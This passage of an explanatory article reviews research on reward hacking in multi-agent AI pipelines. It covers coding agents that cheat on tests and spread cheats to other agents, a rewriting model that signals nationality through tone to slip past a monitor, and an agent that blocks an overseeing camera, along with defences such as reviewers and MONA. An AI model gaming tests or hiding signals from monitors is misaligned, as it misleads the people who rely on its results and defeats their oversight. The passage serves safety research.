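Single attempts also understate the risk. After seeing ten of the Qwen agent's programs, GPT-5.5 went on to cheat in 24.9% of the cases where it had failed a task and received the error report. This percentage covers only tasks it failed at first, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.4%.

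In the experiment closest to a compound pipeline, one agent wrote a plan in ordinary language and another turned it into a program. With the Qwen agent as planner, all 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested produced some cheats. When both agents could revise their work after a failure, the cheating rate was 40.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. With an untampered planner, no model's rate exceeded 1%. An upstream component can thus spread an exploit through advice alone, which is also how a hint generator influences an answer generator.

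### When a few cheats become many

Hu and colleagues also arranged agents in chains, where each agent learned from the previous agent's passing programs. They derived a simple condition under which rare cheats become more common.

Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing programs are cheats and each agent reads $k$ of them before writing its own. The chance of reading exactly one cheat is about $kx$. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that an agent cheats after reading one cheat, and let $u_0$ be the probability that it passes after reading none. Assume that agents never cheat without an example. Cheats then make up about $k\theta_1 x$ of the next agent's attempts, and other passing programs about $u_0$. The share of cheats among its passing programs is therefore roughly $\mathcal{R}x$, where

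$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

Rare cheats die out if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1, much like an infection. The same tendency to cheat can lead to either result:

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Programs read ($k$) | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of cheating after reading one cheat ($\theta_1$) | 8% | 8% |
| Chance of passing after reading none ($u_0$) | 80% | 20% |
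| Propagation factor ($\mathcal{R}$) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of cheats over three agents, roughly | 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% | 1%, 2%, 4% |

On easier tasks, working programs outnumber those that cheat, but few programs pass harder tasks without cheating, so cheating programs make up a larger share of what the next agent reads.

The measured chains followed this pattern. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, Hu and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheat came with comments justifying it, and a factor below 1 without such comments. In the chains, the justifications became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next, and cheating increased. The factor was below 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of tasks and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, and in these cases cheating died down.

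Hu and colleagues had seen the chains before they decided to separate cheats with justifications from those without, so the match between theory and data is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance. A follow-up test is stronger evidence. They mixed known working programs into the pool that agents learned from, and calculated that cheating should stop growing when about 53% of the candidate programs were ones they had added. Cheating increased with no added programs, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%.

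The formula only applies when cheats are a small share of the total. If cheats are already common, a factor below 1 doesn't guarantee that they will die out, because agents that read several cheats may respond differently from agents that read one.

### Routing, combining and reviewing

A cheating component can affect a system even if no other component copies it. In one test, a coordinating model assigned each task to one of four coding agents, based on the agents' past programs and pass records. Several coordinators chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same model, even when they had no information about its size or cost. They relied on a record that overstated the agent's ability, and did not cheat themselves.

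Optimas's PubMedQA system, which uses local rewards to choose a language model for each question, could make the same mistake. If one model exploited a weakness in the global reward, its outputs would win more comparisons and the local reward would direct more questions to it. PubMedQA's multiple-choice answers make such exploitation difficult, but a system that used a language model as its judge would be more vulnerable to it.

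Combining several agents' work helps only if an honest agent succeeds. Hu and colleagues gave a model one program from a cheating agent, three from honest agents, and the test results for all four, then asked it for a final version. When at least one honest program had passed, the final version was a confirmed cheat less than 1% of the time. When none had passed, Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered a cheat in 34.5% of cases with the Qwen agent's programs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 42.7% with the Gemma agent's. Most other models rarely delivered a cheat, and some never did.

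Asking the coding agent to check whether its own program solved the task lowered the cheating rate for every model tested, but most still cheated sometimes. A separate reviewing model worked better. Several reviewers let through few or no cheats, but they also rejected some correct programs. Telling reviewers that a program had passed the tests made most of them more likely to accept a cheat, so a reviewer may do better if it doesn't see the score it is meant to check.

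An imperfect reviewer can stop cheats from spreading. If a reviewer accepts a share $a_H$ of cheats and a share $a_N$ of other passing programs, the propagation factor becomes $\mathcal{R}\,a_H/a_N$. With a factor of 3.40, a reviewer that accepts 90% of the other programs stops the spread if it accepts fewer than about 26% of cheats. Rejecting good programs helps cheats spread, because it removes examples that would dilute them.

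These experiments cover only Python programming and a few known exploits. They bear most directly on Optimas's BigCodeBench system, in which one component drafts a program, another writes tests and a third writes the final version. There is no evidence that this system cheated. But if a program could pass the system's final tests by cheating, the local rewards would learn to score cheating drafts highly, and the validation gate would count the result as progress. Only a separate checker without the same weakness, like the strict one that Hu and colleagues used, would expose the cheating.

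### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Optimas scores a component's output by what happens after it. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards each step according to whether an overseer expects it to be useful. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not see what the step leads to.

Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action $a$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA instead picks

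$$\arg\max_a \; \big[r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. An agent trained this way gains nothing from setting up a later exploit, unless the overseer already thinks that the setting-up step is a good idea. The aim is to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed to earn the undeserved reward and neither would be enough alone.

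Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards for each step. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on independent tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

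The second setting is closer to a pipeline of components. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found nothing. Under MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

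The third setting was a simple grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole and a camera watching the grid ends the game after one box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward, whereas with MONA it learned to push in only one.

In the experiment most relevant to local rewards, Farquhar and colleagues tested a different form of approval. They passed each rewritten loan application to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the quality of its decision as the approval. Reward hacking returned, as the rewriting model learned to signal nationality through tone and the frozen model responded to the signal.

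Optimas labels its comparisons in much the same way, by running the downstream components with fixed configurations and scoring the result. Although Optimas tunes one component at a time, its local rewards therefore reflect the results of every later step. A component can learn to send a signal that downstream components exploit, as long as the signal improves the final score.

MONA gives up some performance in return for this protection, because an overseer can't approve of a good step without seeing why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

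The loss in performance could be large in a pipeline like HotpotQA's, where an overseer would have to judge a hint without seeing the final answer. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make this kind of judgement, it predicted the better output no more often than chance. A stronger model might do better. An overseer could also judge something easier, such as whether a hint follows from the passages, but that would only partly guide the system towards better answers.

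It also isn't clear how well MONA works when the approval comes from a learned model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the camera game. In the original results, agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. With MONA and exact approval, they never did, and they behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, there was again no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly failed at the task. An agent that can barely push a box probably wouldn't have learned to block a camera either, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

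Finally, MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming test, the model could still have written a program that returned the expected outputs one by one. If a component learns to write hints that merely look useful to the overseer, MONA will reward those hints, just as the judges of essays and maths answers rewarded work that only looked good. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are usually easier to spot than multi-step ones, and they recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate.
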